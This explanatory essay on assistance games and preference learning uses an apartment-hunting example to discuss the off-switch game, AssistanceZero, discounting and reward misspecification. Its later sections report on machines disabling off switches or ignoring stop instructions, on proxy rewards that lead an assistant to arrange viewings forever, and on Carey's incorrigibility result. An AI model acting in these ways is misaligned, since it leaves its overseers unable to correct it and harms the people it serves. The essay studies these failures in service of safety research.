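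The extra term also helps when Ana is mistaken about the future. Suppose she expects flat A to be pleasant later because a park is due to open next door, but the assistant knows the council has cancelled the park. The assistant should still believe that she likes parks but stop relying on her forecast. Marklund and Van Roy compare their method with an alternative that scores each action by how far it falls short of the best available action. The alternative recovers what a person wants only if her beliefs about the world are right. With Ana, it might lead the assistant to conclude that she simply likes living at that address.

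They also prove that short clips can reveal a ranking of endless futures, under two assumptions:

- Some reward function, added up step by step, represents the person's preferences among lotteries over endless trajectories.
- She prefers one clip to another exactly when she would prefer the endless future she imagines following it.

Under these assumptions, some reward function and end-state value together reproduce all her choices between clips. For any such pair, the reward function alone ranks the endless futures correctly, so the learner can discard the end-state value. This result comes closest to proving that a short-term problem can stand in for the whole future.

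The proof, however, assumes that the person has a complete ranking of lotteries over endless futures and that a sum of step-by-step rewards can represent it. If such a ranking exists, a learner could use the result to discover it, but the result can't show that it exists.

The person must also expect whatever happens in the clip to have only passing effects, so that in the long run she spends the same share of time in each state wherever she starts. Renting a flat for a year might roughly meet this condition, because twenty years and several moves later it may make little difference which flat Ana took. Emigrating or having a child would not meet it. The proof needs the condition because the reward function it constructs from the clips differs from her true one by her long-run average reward. That difference is a harmless constant if the average is the same from every starting point, but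 it isn't constant if some choices change the average permanently.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 25-square grid. One believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the other side, so the two often chose differently. From about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips, the learner recovered their shared reward function with a typical error of 0.1, where rewards ranged from 0 to 1. It learned more slowly when the end-state values were larger. Comparing clips that ended in the same square reduced this slowdown, as with Ana's third flat.

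The simulated people chose according to the same formula that the learner was fitting, so the test shows that the method works when the formula is right. The test also used 15,000 questions about 25 squares, which is more than Ana would answer. But if she ignores the future when she compares clips, the learner can still recover her rewards by setting the end-state value to zero. A learner that leaves the term out can't account for the future if she does think ahead.

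### What discounting leaves out

The sum of rewards over an endless future may be infinite, and two infinite totals are no use for choosing a flat. The usual remedy is to set the discount factor γ a little below 1. If no step can give more than 1 point, the total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). Everything after the first H steps is worth at most

γᴴ/(1 − γ)

A small change in γ makes an enormous difference to how much this is.

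| Discount factor | Most that all steps can be worth | Most that steps after the first 500 can be worth | Steps needed to cover 99% of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.66 | 459 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | About 9,500 | About 46,000 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, an assistant can look only 500 steps ahead, assign no value to the end state, and underrate any plan by at most 0.66 points. With a factor of 0.9999, the same cutoff could leave out 95 per cent of the discounted value. The short problem is therefore a good substitute for the discounted problem at 0.99. Whether it is also a good substitute for Ana's future depends on whether she cares about later years as little as that factor implies.

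If a step is a day, a factor of 0.99 makes a day one year from now count about one thirty-ninth as much as today. Few people would agree to that if they saw it written down. Suppose the model gives later days, on average, d times as much weight as days in the first year. Flat A then scores 20 + 50d and flat B scores 26 + 34d, so A scores higher only if d is above 0.375. A daily factor of 0.99 makes d less than 0.1, and the assistant picks B. With a factor of 0.9999 and the later value spread evenly over the following ten years, d is about 0.82 and the assistant picks A. A designer who chose 0.99 to make the calculations easier would therefore also have determined which flat the assistant picks for Ana.

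A discount factor also can't be interpreted without knowing how long each step is. The same 0.99 applied once a year would make d greater than 0.9 over those ten years.

Marklund and Van Roy avoid choosing a discount factor by comparing futures as γ approaches 1. The future with the higher average reward per step then ranks higher, and if the averages are equal, any lasting difference in the totals decides. But suppose one life starts with an advantage of 1,000 points, and another is better by a hundredth of a point every day from then on. The second life takes 100,000 days, or about 274 years, to catch up. It still ranks higher because the model's future never ends, though Ana could reasonably disagree with that ranking too.

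### When one round is enough

In an assistance game, the machine has another reason to look far ahead, because what it will learn later affects what it should do now. Planning over all the beliefs it might come to have usually takes too much computing. One shortcut is to plan as though the machine will know the person's goal for certain after the current round. This assumption is normally too optimistic, and it leaves the machine no reason to accept a worse result now in order to learn more about the goal.

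*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies a class of games in which the shortcut gives exactly the right answer. Its example is a building game that starts with two stacked blocks. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The person places one block, and then the robot places the other. Each correct block scores 1 and each incorrect one scores −1.

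Suppose the robot starts with a 20 per cent probability that the person wants the wide shape, and assumes that she builds as if she were alone. She puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the wide shape would have to start there, while someone who wanted the tall one could place either block first and would start at the side half the time. The robot's probability for the wide shape therefore rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third. The tall shape still has the higher probability, so the robot puts its block on top and finishes that shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side, which also makes the tall shape. Whenever the robot starts with less than a one-third probability for the wide shape, she can't get it, no matter how rational the robot assumes she is.

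The robot can fix this by assuming that she chooses her move partly to inform it. If she wanted the tall shape, she would put her block on top, because that is never right for the wide shape and so leaves no doubt. If she puts it at the side instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the wide shape, whatever it believed before.

The shortcut solves the full game exactly when the following conditions hold:

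- Every possible goal has at least one action that signals it, and no action signals two goals.
- Signalling costs nothing. Someone who wants the tall shape loses nothing by placing the top block first.
- The person and the robot are both perfectly rational, or approach perfect rationality as a limit.

The proof is that after one signal, the pair do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start, and no strategy can do better. Checking the conditions and finding the signals takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has.

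Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac of Princeton University also used the building game as their test. They calculated what each kind of robot would believe across a range of starting probabilities and levels of human rationality, and reported no trials with people. Their analysis shows how demanding the theorem's assumption of perfect rationality is. In some cases the benefit of sending the clear signal becomes exponentially small, but a perfectly rational person still sends it. A real person might well see no difference and put the block in the wrong place.

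Ana could meet the conditions in a small way. If she is going to view both flats regardless, she loses nothing by asking to see the canal flat first when she cares most about quiet and the tram flat first when she cares most about the journey. But each goal needs its own action, so two viewing orders can signal only two goals. Typed messages could signal more, but the assistant would have to know which message goes with which goal.

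The shortcut also simplifies the problem less than it seems to. The robot no longer has to plan for its own future uncertainty, but it still needs the value of the whole remaining game for each possible goal, calculated as if everyone knew that goal. The proof assumes that these end-state values are correct. A theorem of this kind can show that Ana's assistant needs only one round to find out what she wants, but it can't be used to predict what flat A will be like in ten years.

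### Preferences without complete worlds

All these methods start from complete futures and are designed to avoid using them. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory that doesn't need complete futures. It attaches preferences to propositions, such as "Ana takes the canal flat" or "Ana's office moves", however much of the future they leave open.

Every proposition gets a probability and a desirability, which measures how good it would be to learn that the proposition is true. If X and Y can't both be true, then

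des(X or Y) = [P(X)des(X) + P(Y)des(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

The desirability of a vague proposition is the average of the desirabilities of the more precise propositions it covers, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 35 per cent probability that Ana takes the canal flat and her office stays put, and a 15 per cent probability that she takes it and the office moves. These two cases scored 1 and 0 earlier, so taking the canal flat has a desirability of 0.35/0.5, or 0.7. The tram flat scored 0.6, so the canal flat is the better choice.

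Ana could split the good case further by whether the neighbours are quiet or noisy. If quiet neighbours account for three quarters of its probability, scores of 1.1 for quiet and 0.7 for noisy average to 1, as they should. She can stop splitting at any point and never has to describe a case in which everything is settled. The end-state value of 50 for flat A fits this scheme as the desirability of "Ana is living in flat A a year from now".

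*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a forum post, gives two reasons to prefer this theory to Savage's. A model of someone's beliefs should cover every proposition she can consider, including ones about herself, such as "I will take the canal flat". It should also leave out anything she is sure can't happen. Savage's theory has trouble with both. It defines an act as a rule that pairs each state of the world with an outcome, and it requires preferences among all such acts. Ana would need a preference about an act that causes a nuclear war if it rains, even though she is certain that nothing she chooses could do that.

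The alignment researcher Abram Demski made a related case in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). He objected to the assumption that a rational agent must have a utility function that a computer could calculate from a complete description of the universe. He argued that consistent expectations about events are enough, and that the agent can revise them as it learns more. Suppose Ana hopes that her family will one day return to the village they came from. If the future is endless, no finite part of it could show that they never will, so a program that read the future year by year might never be able to score it. But Ana can easily say how likely she thinks their return is and how much she would like it.

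If this is right, Russell could define human objectives without mentioning complete futures. An assistant would need to know Ana's attitudes to propositions she can understand, which are far more reasonable to ask her about than complete futures.

One commenter on the forum post objected that Savage's "states", "acts" and "consequences" can stretch to cover almost anything, including facts about the person herself. The commenter also asked whether the person has to provide more under Jeffrey and Bolker's theory than under Savage's, since theirs requires a much more structured set of objects than an order of preference.

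A reply to another question contains a stronger objection to using propositions to defend the whole-future ranking. In its standard form, the theory still assumes complete and consistent preferences. Ana must be able to compare any two propositions in the model, including "I have quiet neighbours and a long journey" and "I have noisy neighbours and a short one". If she can't, her ranking still has a gap, even without complete futures. According to the reply, which cites work by the philosopher Richard Bradley on incomplete attitudes, theorists can relax this assumption and keep the propositions.

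Savage's problem also arises again in a different form. Suppose Ana gives the good case a score of 1, but when she thinks about the neighbours separately, she scores quiet ones at 1.1 and noisy ones at −0.1. These average to 0.8, which lowers the canal flat from 0.7 to 0.56 and puts the tram flat ahead. The averaging rule shows that her judgements conflict, but it doesn't determine which one she should change. She may have overlooked the noise when she gave the first score, or she may be dwelling on it now because the assistant has just asked her about it.

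## What have designers gained from the idealization?

Physicists accept the frictionless slope because it gives them useful answers, and assistance games have given designers some useful answers too. If those answers depend on treating Ana as though she ranked whole futures, they are a good reason to keep doing so.

### Why an assistant would accept a veto

Suppose Ana has authorised her assistant to sign a lease in her name. It has found a flat, and it can sign at once, drop the flat, or send her the lease and do whatever she decides. Let u be how much better off she would be with this lease than without it. The assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that u is +10 and a 40 per cent chance that u is −20, but Ana knows which it is.

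Signing is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, on average. Dropping the flat is worth 0. If the assistant asks Ana, she accepts the lease when u is +10 and refuses it when u is −20, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed the same choice for a robot with an off switch. The robot can disable the switch and carry out its plan, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait, leaving the person free to press the switch. Its only objective is to do what is best for her, but it is uncertain how good the plan is.

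The proof that waiting is never worse is short. An informed person ends up with u if u is positive and 0 otherwise, which is max(u, 0). That is never less than u and never less than 0, so its average can't be less than the average of either:

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

Waiting is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to u being positive and some to its being negative, however confident the robot is. If Ana's assistant were 90 per cent sure that u was +10, signing would be worth 7 and asking would be worth 9.

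Asking Ana is better than the best choice the assistant could make alone by the smaller of two amounts: the average gain it would miss by dropping the flat and the average loss it would cause by signing. For the first lease these are 6 and 8, so asking is 6 points better. For the second they are 9 and 2, so asking is 2 points better. This advantage is again the value of information, since the assistant learns from Ana's decision whether u is positive.

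All of this depends on Ana's decision being connected to u. If she tossed a coin, asking her about the first lease would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the assistant would do better to drop the flat. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about a switch that lightning might trip. They contrast their result with 2015 work by Nate Soares and colleagues, who tried to adjust a machine's utility function so that it would accept being switched off. At best, that made the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

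### When Ana gets it wrong

Now suppose Ana makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the lease is good or bad. She accepts a good lease with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so asking her about the first lease is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

Asking beats dropping the flat only if e is below 3/7 (about 43 per cent). For the second lease, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, asking is worth 9 − 11e and signing is worth 7, so asking is better only if e is below 2/11 (about 18 per cent). An assistant certain that the lease was good would sign without asking if there were any chance of Ana wrongly refusing it.

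Sometimes that is the right thing to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and it would be irresponsible to offer her an off switch.

They assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their formula, the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead is

1/(1 + exp(−u/β))

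where a higher β means more mistakes. If β is 10, Ana wrongly refuses a lease worth +10 about 27 per cent of the time but wrongly accepts one worth −20 only 12 per cent of the time. Asking her about the first lease is then worth about 3.4.

They also showed that when the robot's beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is σ²s − |μ|c. Here s is how steeply, on average, the chance of approval rises with u, and c is the probability that the person overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if those overrulings had nothing to do with u. The robot therefore has most reason to wait when it is very unsure and the person's decisions track her interests closely.

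Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, 2017) thought that bell-shaped beliefs and this formula for mistakes were often unnatural assumptions. They solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, and found that five numbers are enough to solve it. For Ana's lease, these are the probability that it is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and her chances of accepting a good lease and a bad one.

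Keeping the last two numbers separate can change the answer. Suppose Ana views flats only on sunny Sundays, and accepts every good lease but also 80 per cent of the bad ones. She is wrong 32 per cent of the time overall, well below 43 per cent, but asking her is worth 6 − 0.8 × 8, or −0.4, so the assistant should drop the flat. If she had been wrong about 32 per cent of the good leases and 32 per cent of the bad ones, asking would have been worth about 1.5.

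In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, the person's mistakes can affect both the choices from which the robot learns her utilities and the judgement to which it may later defer.

Designers can't solve this by making the assistant doubt everything, since an assistant with no idea what Ana likes wouldn't know which of 400 leases to send her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that received a noisy signal of each customer's preferences. The robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the signal justified. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from.

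Their game also has only one round, and the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the assistant could learn about the flat another way, it might ignore Ana's message to stop, have the walls checked for damp, and then decide for itself. And the calculation uses the assistant's own probabilities, which may be wrong.

### Can an assistant leave someone worse off?

Russell reports a broader result, that a robot that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to people. He says this requires certain assumptions about the "support and bias" of the robot's prior, its starting beliefs about what the person wants.

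One would expect this if the assistant can always do nothing. Ana can then act as she would have without it, and the two of them get whatever she would have got alone, so the best strategy for the pair can't do worse than that on average.

It is an average over the assistant's beliefs, though, so those beliefs have to be reasonable. The prior's support is the set of goals to which it gives nonzero probability. If the assistant initially gives zero probability to Ana caring about noise, Bayes' rule will keep it at zero whatever she does. A prior is biased when its probabilities don't match the true frequencies. An assistant that is 90 per cent sure a lease suits people like Ana, when it suits only 40 per cent of them, expects to gain 7 points by signing but loses 8 on average.

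Even with a perfect prior, the result doesn't guarantee that every person benefits. Suppose the assistant can't reach its customers in time and signs the lease that has a 90 per cent chance of being good. Customers gain 7 points on average, but one in ten loses 20.

Russell cites *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which gave assistance games their original name, for the proof. Its abstract lists different results, including a proof that a person's best behaviour alone isn't her best behaviour with an assistant, because she sometimes does better by teaching it.

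### Building houses in Minecraft

Those results cover an assistant that has already solved its game. *AssistanceZero* describes an attempt to solve a large one. Its setting is based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. The person and the assistant can both move around, place blocks and break them, but only the person sees the blueprint of the house they are building. The pair gains 1 point for each correct placement or removal and loses 1 for each incorrect one.

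The assistant estimates which of ten block types (including air) belongs in each of 1,100 positions. This takes 11,000 probabilities, and the assistant never has to list the 10⁴⁰⁰ or so possible blueprints. Boutilier and colleagues made their house-buying problem manageable in much the same way, by breaking a huge objective into small parts. The assistant can also start useful work, such as digging a foundation, when it knows very little about the blueprint, though it needs to know a lot to add decorations.

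AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero simulates sequences of moves, using a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. These simulations require the score of each move and the position that follows it. A building assistant has access to neither, because the score depends on the hidden blueprint and the next position depends partly on what the person does. AssistanceZero therefore also trains the network to predict the blueprint and the person's next action, and uses those predictions to plan.

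The researchers first compared AssistanceZero with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that adjusts behaviour directly from the score, by pairing each assistant with a simulated builder. The basic PPO assistant built none of the house. Early in training most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. The best PPO version built 7 per cent of the house, and AssistanceZero built 27 per cent. With AssistanceZero's help, the builder had to place or break 158 blocks instead of 200.

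One PPO version, trained on the shared score, built −4.2 per cent of the house, meaning that its own actions took the building further from the blueprint. Solving the game ensures non-negative value, but a program that only tries to solve it can do harm.

The researchers also had to predict how people build. They tried simulated builders that pursued the score more or less optimally, but these finished about 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42 per cent. Assistants that trained with these builders did worst. The researchers did better with a model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions. This model finished 44 per cent in the same time. So treating people as though they maximised a reward function was a mistake in practice, even when everyone knew what the reward function was.

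They then used this more lifelike builder to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on how companies train language models. One had learned to predict a builder's next action, much as coding assistants complete a programmer's line. The other had additional training to imitate an expert human helper.

| Assistant | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated builder | Share of the house built by the assistant |
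|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction and imitation | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built a house alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human player. The order varied, and they didn't know which assistant was which. On a five-point scale, they rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and they broke one extra block, it would break the other extra blocks.

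*AssistanceZero* presents assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. The experiments don't include that full method, which the researchers thought would be hard to apply because people would have to judge whether a single step left was more helpful than a single step up. They compared AssistanceZero only with the imitation stage that usually comes before people compare answers.

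The study also can't show whether people have objectives of the kind the theory assumes, because the researchers supplied the objective. They assigned each participant a randomly chosen house to build and let them see the blueprint as they worked, whereas Ana has no such blueprint when she chooses a flat.

### Learning to work together

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies how well a person and an assistant can do if they start without a shared language and must learn one through use. Suppose Ana wants one of three kinds of listing each morning. She presses one of four buttons, and the assistant responds with one of five searches. Her policy assigns a button to each preference, and the assistant's policy assigns a search to each button. There are 4³ × 5⁴, or 40,000, possible pairs of policies. With twenty preferences, ten buttons and ten searches, there would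 be 10³⁰.

The paper measures failure by assistance regret:

α × (the most that any fixed pair of policies could have earned) − (what the two players earned)

Both amounts are totals over all the rounds, and the best fixed pair is the one that looks best in hindsight. The factor α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that pair's total that the players have to match. The paper's learning methods for the person and the assistant work with α at 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. (Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not Ana's error rate.) If the best fixed pair would have earned 0.9 per round, these methods guarantee that the players' average approaches at least 0.57.

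It may approach that level slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, total regret grows no faster than T^(3/4) over T rounds, so halving the average shortfall can take sixteen times as many rounds. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the rate improves to T^(1/2), and halving the shortfall takes four times as many.

No fast method can guarantee a better factor than 0.63, unless two classes of computing problem that researchers generally believe to be different are the same. The proof uses games in which Ana's buttons only send signals. Each search satisfies some of her preferences, and the designer has to connect a limited number of buttons to searches that together satisfy as many preferences as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 63 per cent of the best coverage is intractable. So an objective small enough to fit in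 a table can still be very hard to optimize. In these games the difficulty would disappear if Ana had a button for every preference.

The guarantee requires a lot of both players. After each round the assistant has to learn how much reward the pair earned, so in practice Ana would have to score every morning's listings. She also has to follow a learning algorithm herself, and it must change her habits only rarely so that the assistant can keep up. This is a stronger requirement than in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, where both players know the assistant's prior from the start.

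The theorem also assumes that the sequence of Ana's changing preferences is settled before play begins. The paper gives an example in which an adversary instead chooses each new preference after seeing how the game has gone. There are ten preferences and nine buttons, and the assistant scores 1 for guessing the preference and 0 otherwise. In hindsight, some fixed pair of policies would have been right in at least 90 per cent of rounds. But the adversary can hold the learners to 50 per cent on average, which is less than 63 per cent of that ideal, and further practice doesn't help.

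Real people aren't adversaries, and their tastes may shift in ways that do little harm. But the theorem doesn't apply to Ana if the listings the assistant shows her change what she wants the next day. It also doesn't cover long projects with one fixed preference, which the authors leave for future work.

### Did the definition do any work?

The off-switch game uses one number in place of a ranking of whole futures, the building game uses a blueprint, and the learning algorithms use a table of rewards. A defender of the idealization could say that the second claim predicts this, because an assistant needs very little of the ranking, but a critic could say that the researchers managed well without the ranking.

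The critic is right about the mathematics. The off-switch proof works for any number u whose sign the person knows, including one that measures how much Ana will enjoy next Tuesday. The assistant also doesn't have to be unsure of her preferences, since it could know them perfectly and be unsure whether the flat is damp.

*AssistanceZero* credits the idea of an assistance game partly to Alan Fern and colleagues. In 2014, they modelled a digital assistant that has to work out a user's hidden goal, which can be as simple as finding a file.

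The defender's claim that little is needed has a weakness too. The researchers chose tasks with small objectives, such as breaking a block in Minecraft, which has no effect on anyone's career, so their success can't tell us how often real tasks have small objectives. And in the off-switch game, the assistant needs to know so little because Ana is supposed to know the rest. But she doesn't know u either if it covers everything that will follow from the lease. She may well know it if it covers only what she can foresee, but then nobody has used the whole-future definition.

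*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a proposal for training agents on learned models of what users want, makes a similar criticism of assistance games in general. It says that the user might solve the formal game efficiently by transmitting her reward function, after which both players could run an ordinary learning algorithm. This is easy in the game, which assumes that she has observed her reward function, but nobody could transmit a ranking of 2¹⁰⁰ futures. The paper still credits the game with important insights into alignment.

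The defender can fairly answer that Ana needs to know only the sign of u, and doesn't have to get it right every time. For the first lease, an error rate below 43 per cent is enough, and people may often achieve that even with decisions that shape their lives.

Checking whether Ana manages it requires a standard for counting her mistakes, so the definition of preference matters here. Suppose the assistant asks her about past leases. A week after each decision she thinks she was right nine times out of ten, but a year later she thinks so only half the time. By the first standard e is 0.1, and asking her about the new lease is worth 4.6. By the second e is 0.5, and asking is worth −1, so the assistant should drop the flat. The whole-future definition favours the later verdict because it counts the year she spent living in each place. It can't supply a final verdict, which would require knowing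 how the rest of her life went and how it would have gone elsewhere.

Designers also benefit from separating what a person wants from what she approves of. *AssistanceZero* suggests training language models in a game where the hidden goal is a written task or a set of tests that a program should pass. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still score badly, because the score depends on the task and not on the user's reaction. This is an advantage over training on approval, but designers can get it with a list of tests, without assuming that the user ranks whole futures.

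The best argument for the wider definition is that it can give an assistant a reason to ask even when it thinks it has finished learning. Suppose the assistant is certain, from the rent, travelling time and noise, that a lease is worth +10 to Ana, and she wrongly refuses good leases 5 per cent of the time. Signing without asking is worth 10 and asking her first is worth 9.5, so it signs. Now suppose it allows a 10 per cent chance that something outside its model, such as her father's health, makes the lease worth −20, and that she would wrongly accept such a lease 5 per cent of the time. Signing is then worth 7 and asking is worth 8.45, so it asks. With these payoffs, it asks whenever it puts the chance of such a factor above about 2.6 per cent.

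The critic can rightly reply that "she may care about something we left out" justifies the doubt without any ranking of futures. But a designer still has to decide how much doubt to build in, and too much makes the assistant useless. The doubt can be close to zero for a program that places blocks in a game. For one that signs leases, the designer has to consider Ana's job, her savings, her family and whatever else a lease could affect over the years. A definition of her objectives that covers only the flat gives the designer no reason to consider any of these.

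## Do small errors in the assumed ranking stay small?

A designer who gives an assistant a simplified version of Ana's objectives needs the simplification to cause only small errors when the assistant acts on it. In the slippery slope example, an engineer could work out the error in advance. An assistant's errors are harder to limit because it searches for the highest-scoring option, which can be terrible under the right objectives even when the assumed ones are only slightly wrong.

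### Leaving out something Ana values

Suppose Ana lets her assistant divide her 100 free hours a month between evenings at home and time with friends. Her utility from x hours at home and y hours with friends is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra hour of either is worth less than the one before. The designers built the assistant to help people enjoy their homes, so it counts only x.

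Ana's utility is 7.8 with an even split, 6.8 with 90 hours at home and 10 with friends, and 4.6 with 99 and 1. It is about 0 with 99.99 and 0.01, which leaves 36 seconds a month for friends, and it falls without limit as y approaches zero. An assistant that scores each plan as ln x will still go from 99 hours at home to 99.99, even though this adds only 0.01 to its score.

A short trial might not reveal the problem. If Ana had been spending 20 hours at home and 80 with friends, her utility would have started at 7.4. The first 30 hours the assistant moved would raise it to 7.8, and the next 30 would bring it back to 7.4. She would be worse off than when she started only once the assistant had moved more than 60 hours.

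In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied this problem in general. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. She gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until it has maximized that objective. Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but its objective includes only the first two. Total utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell. The same happened when the objective consisted of any other pair of attributes.

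They proved that a loss of this kind is unavoidable under two conditions:

- If the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than any level of utility the person cares to name. (In mathematical terms, the possible states at or above each level of utility form a compact set.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

If the omitted attribute can fall without limit, so can the person's utility. This is true whichever attributes the objective leaves out and whatever route the robot takes. Without the first condition, the robot could follow some incomplete objective forever and keep returning the person's utility to an acceptable level.

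Ana's example meets both conditions because ln y has no lower limit. If her friends came round for ten hours a month whatever the assistant planned, her utility couldn't fall below 6.8. The loss would also be limited if her utility were √x + √y. An even split would then give her a utility of 14.1 and a month without friends would give her 10, so the same omission could lower her utility by at most 4.1.

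Both formulas rank every division of the 100 hours in the same order, because both increase with x times y. The assistant could therefore never learn from Ana's choices between definite plans which formula is right, or whether her possible loss has a limit. The formulas differ only over gambles. With the logarithm, Ana would refuse a gamble with any chance of a lonely month, however small, if the month were lonely enough. Few people would choose this way, so unlimited losses may be rare, but a limited loss can still be ruinous.

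Adding something Ana doesn't value can also do great harm. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a machine can go badly wrong if its objective gives even a small reward to something that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. Suppose a new lease is worth 100 points to Ana, she needs one every five years, and viewings are worth nothing in themselves. Her designers add 5 points for each month in which the assistant arranges viewings. If the assistant maximises its average monthly score, it will arrange viewings for ever and never find her a flat. That earns it 5 points a month, whereas finding a flat after a month and then waiting until she needs the next one earns only 1.75. The assistant lost the earlier bonus for booking a viewing once the viewing was over, but it keeps this one.

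### Wrong assumptions about how Ana chooses

An assistant can also have the right list of attributes and still learn the wrong things about them. The usual models of human choice assume that people make either no mistakes or fewer mistakes when more is at stake. These models are misspecified, meaning that none of the hypotheses they allow is true.

A slightly wrong model can make an assistant nearly certain of something false, and more evidence can make the problem worse. Suppose an assistant assumes that people who care most about quiet ask to see a canal flat first 55 per cent of the time, and people who care most about the journey do so 45 per cent of the time. Ana cares most about the journey, but the website lists canal flats first, so she asks for one 52 per cent of the time, seven percentage points more than the assistant assumes. If the assistant starts with even odds, it is 69 per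 cent sure after 100 requests that she cares most about quiet, and 99.97 per cent sure after 1,000.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked when small errors in a model of human behavior lead to only small errors in the inferred reward function. They first showed that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, a model can be arbitrarily close to the truth for every situation and every possible reward function, and the squared error in the inferred reward function can still exceed half of the largest possible value.

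To prove this, they constructed a bias that applied only to the exact actions in the data. It is as if Ana were unusually likely to offer £1,013 a month in rent, but not £1,012 or £1,014. They thought this was unlikely to happen in practice, and showed that a better result holds under an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable to her never makes her switch to vanilla. Under this assumption,

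average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the real ones, averaged over the situations the person encounters, and c is larger when the assumption holds more strongly. Halving D halves the limit on the squared error, so the limit on the typical error falls by about 30 per cent.

Hong and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They used simulated biases and one they derived from real people's play, and found that small errors in the human model didn't lead to large errors in the reward. They also described a simple navigation problem that violates their assumption.

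Their result doesn't limit how badly an assistant could perform. They deliberately left out such a limit because some environments magnify even a small error in the reward function. Whether a small error stays small also depends on how the error is measured. Suppose Ana's true scores are 0.49 for the canal flat and 0.51 for the tram flat, and the assistant infers 0.51 and 0.49. Each score is off by only 0.02, but the assistant recommends the wrong flat. If it had inferred 490 and 510, it would have recommended the right one despite much larger errors in the scores.

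Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticised the distance that Hong and colleagues used for this reason. Their own measure ignores differences that can't affect the order of policies, such as added constants and changes of scale. It ranges from 0, when two reward functions put all policies in the same order, to 1. The almost-right numbers for the two flats are at distance 1 from the truth. Skalse and Abate concluded that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors, and pointed out that Hong and colleagues hadn't established whether strong log-concavity usually holds.

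The earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) addressed only whether the inferred reward function was equivalent to the true one, so it couldn't separate small errors from large ones. But it showed that designers can't fix a faulty human model by processing its output. If a wrong model misleads the learner, so does anything computed from it, such as a list of the flats Ana would probably choose.

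The two groups agree that nobody will ever have a perfect model of human choice, except perhaps for narrow tasks. Hong and colleagues give designers a good reason to improve their models anyway, but no way to tell when a model is good enough for choosing Ana's flat, because a limit on the error in the scores is useful only if it is smaller than the difference between the flats' scores.

### When the assistant ignores the off switch

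Ana could catch many of these errors if the assistant stopped when she told it to. The off-switch result gives an uncertain machine a reason to stop, but only if the machine is uncertain about the assumption that is wrong.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how this can fail, using a series of small games in which the machine's reward function may contain a mistake. A hidden number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to her, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A safe action is worth 1. In 10 per cent of cases, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus. The faulty machine then assigns the risky action a value of at least 2, so it takes that action whatever she says. In half of those cases she loses 50, which brings her average result down to about −1.05 even if everything else goes perfectly.

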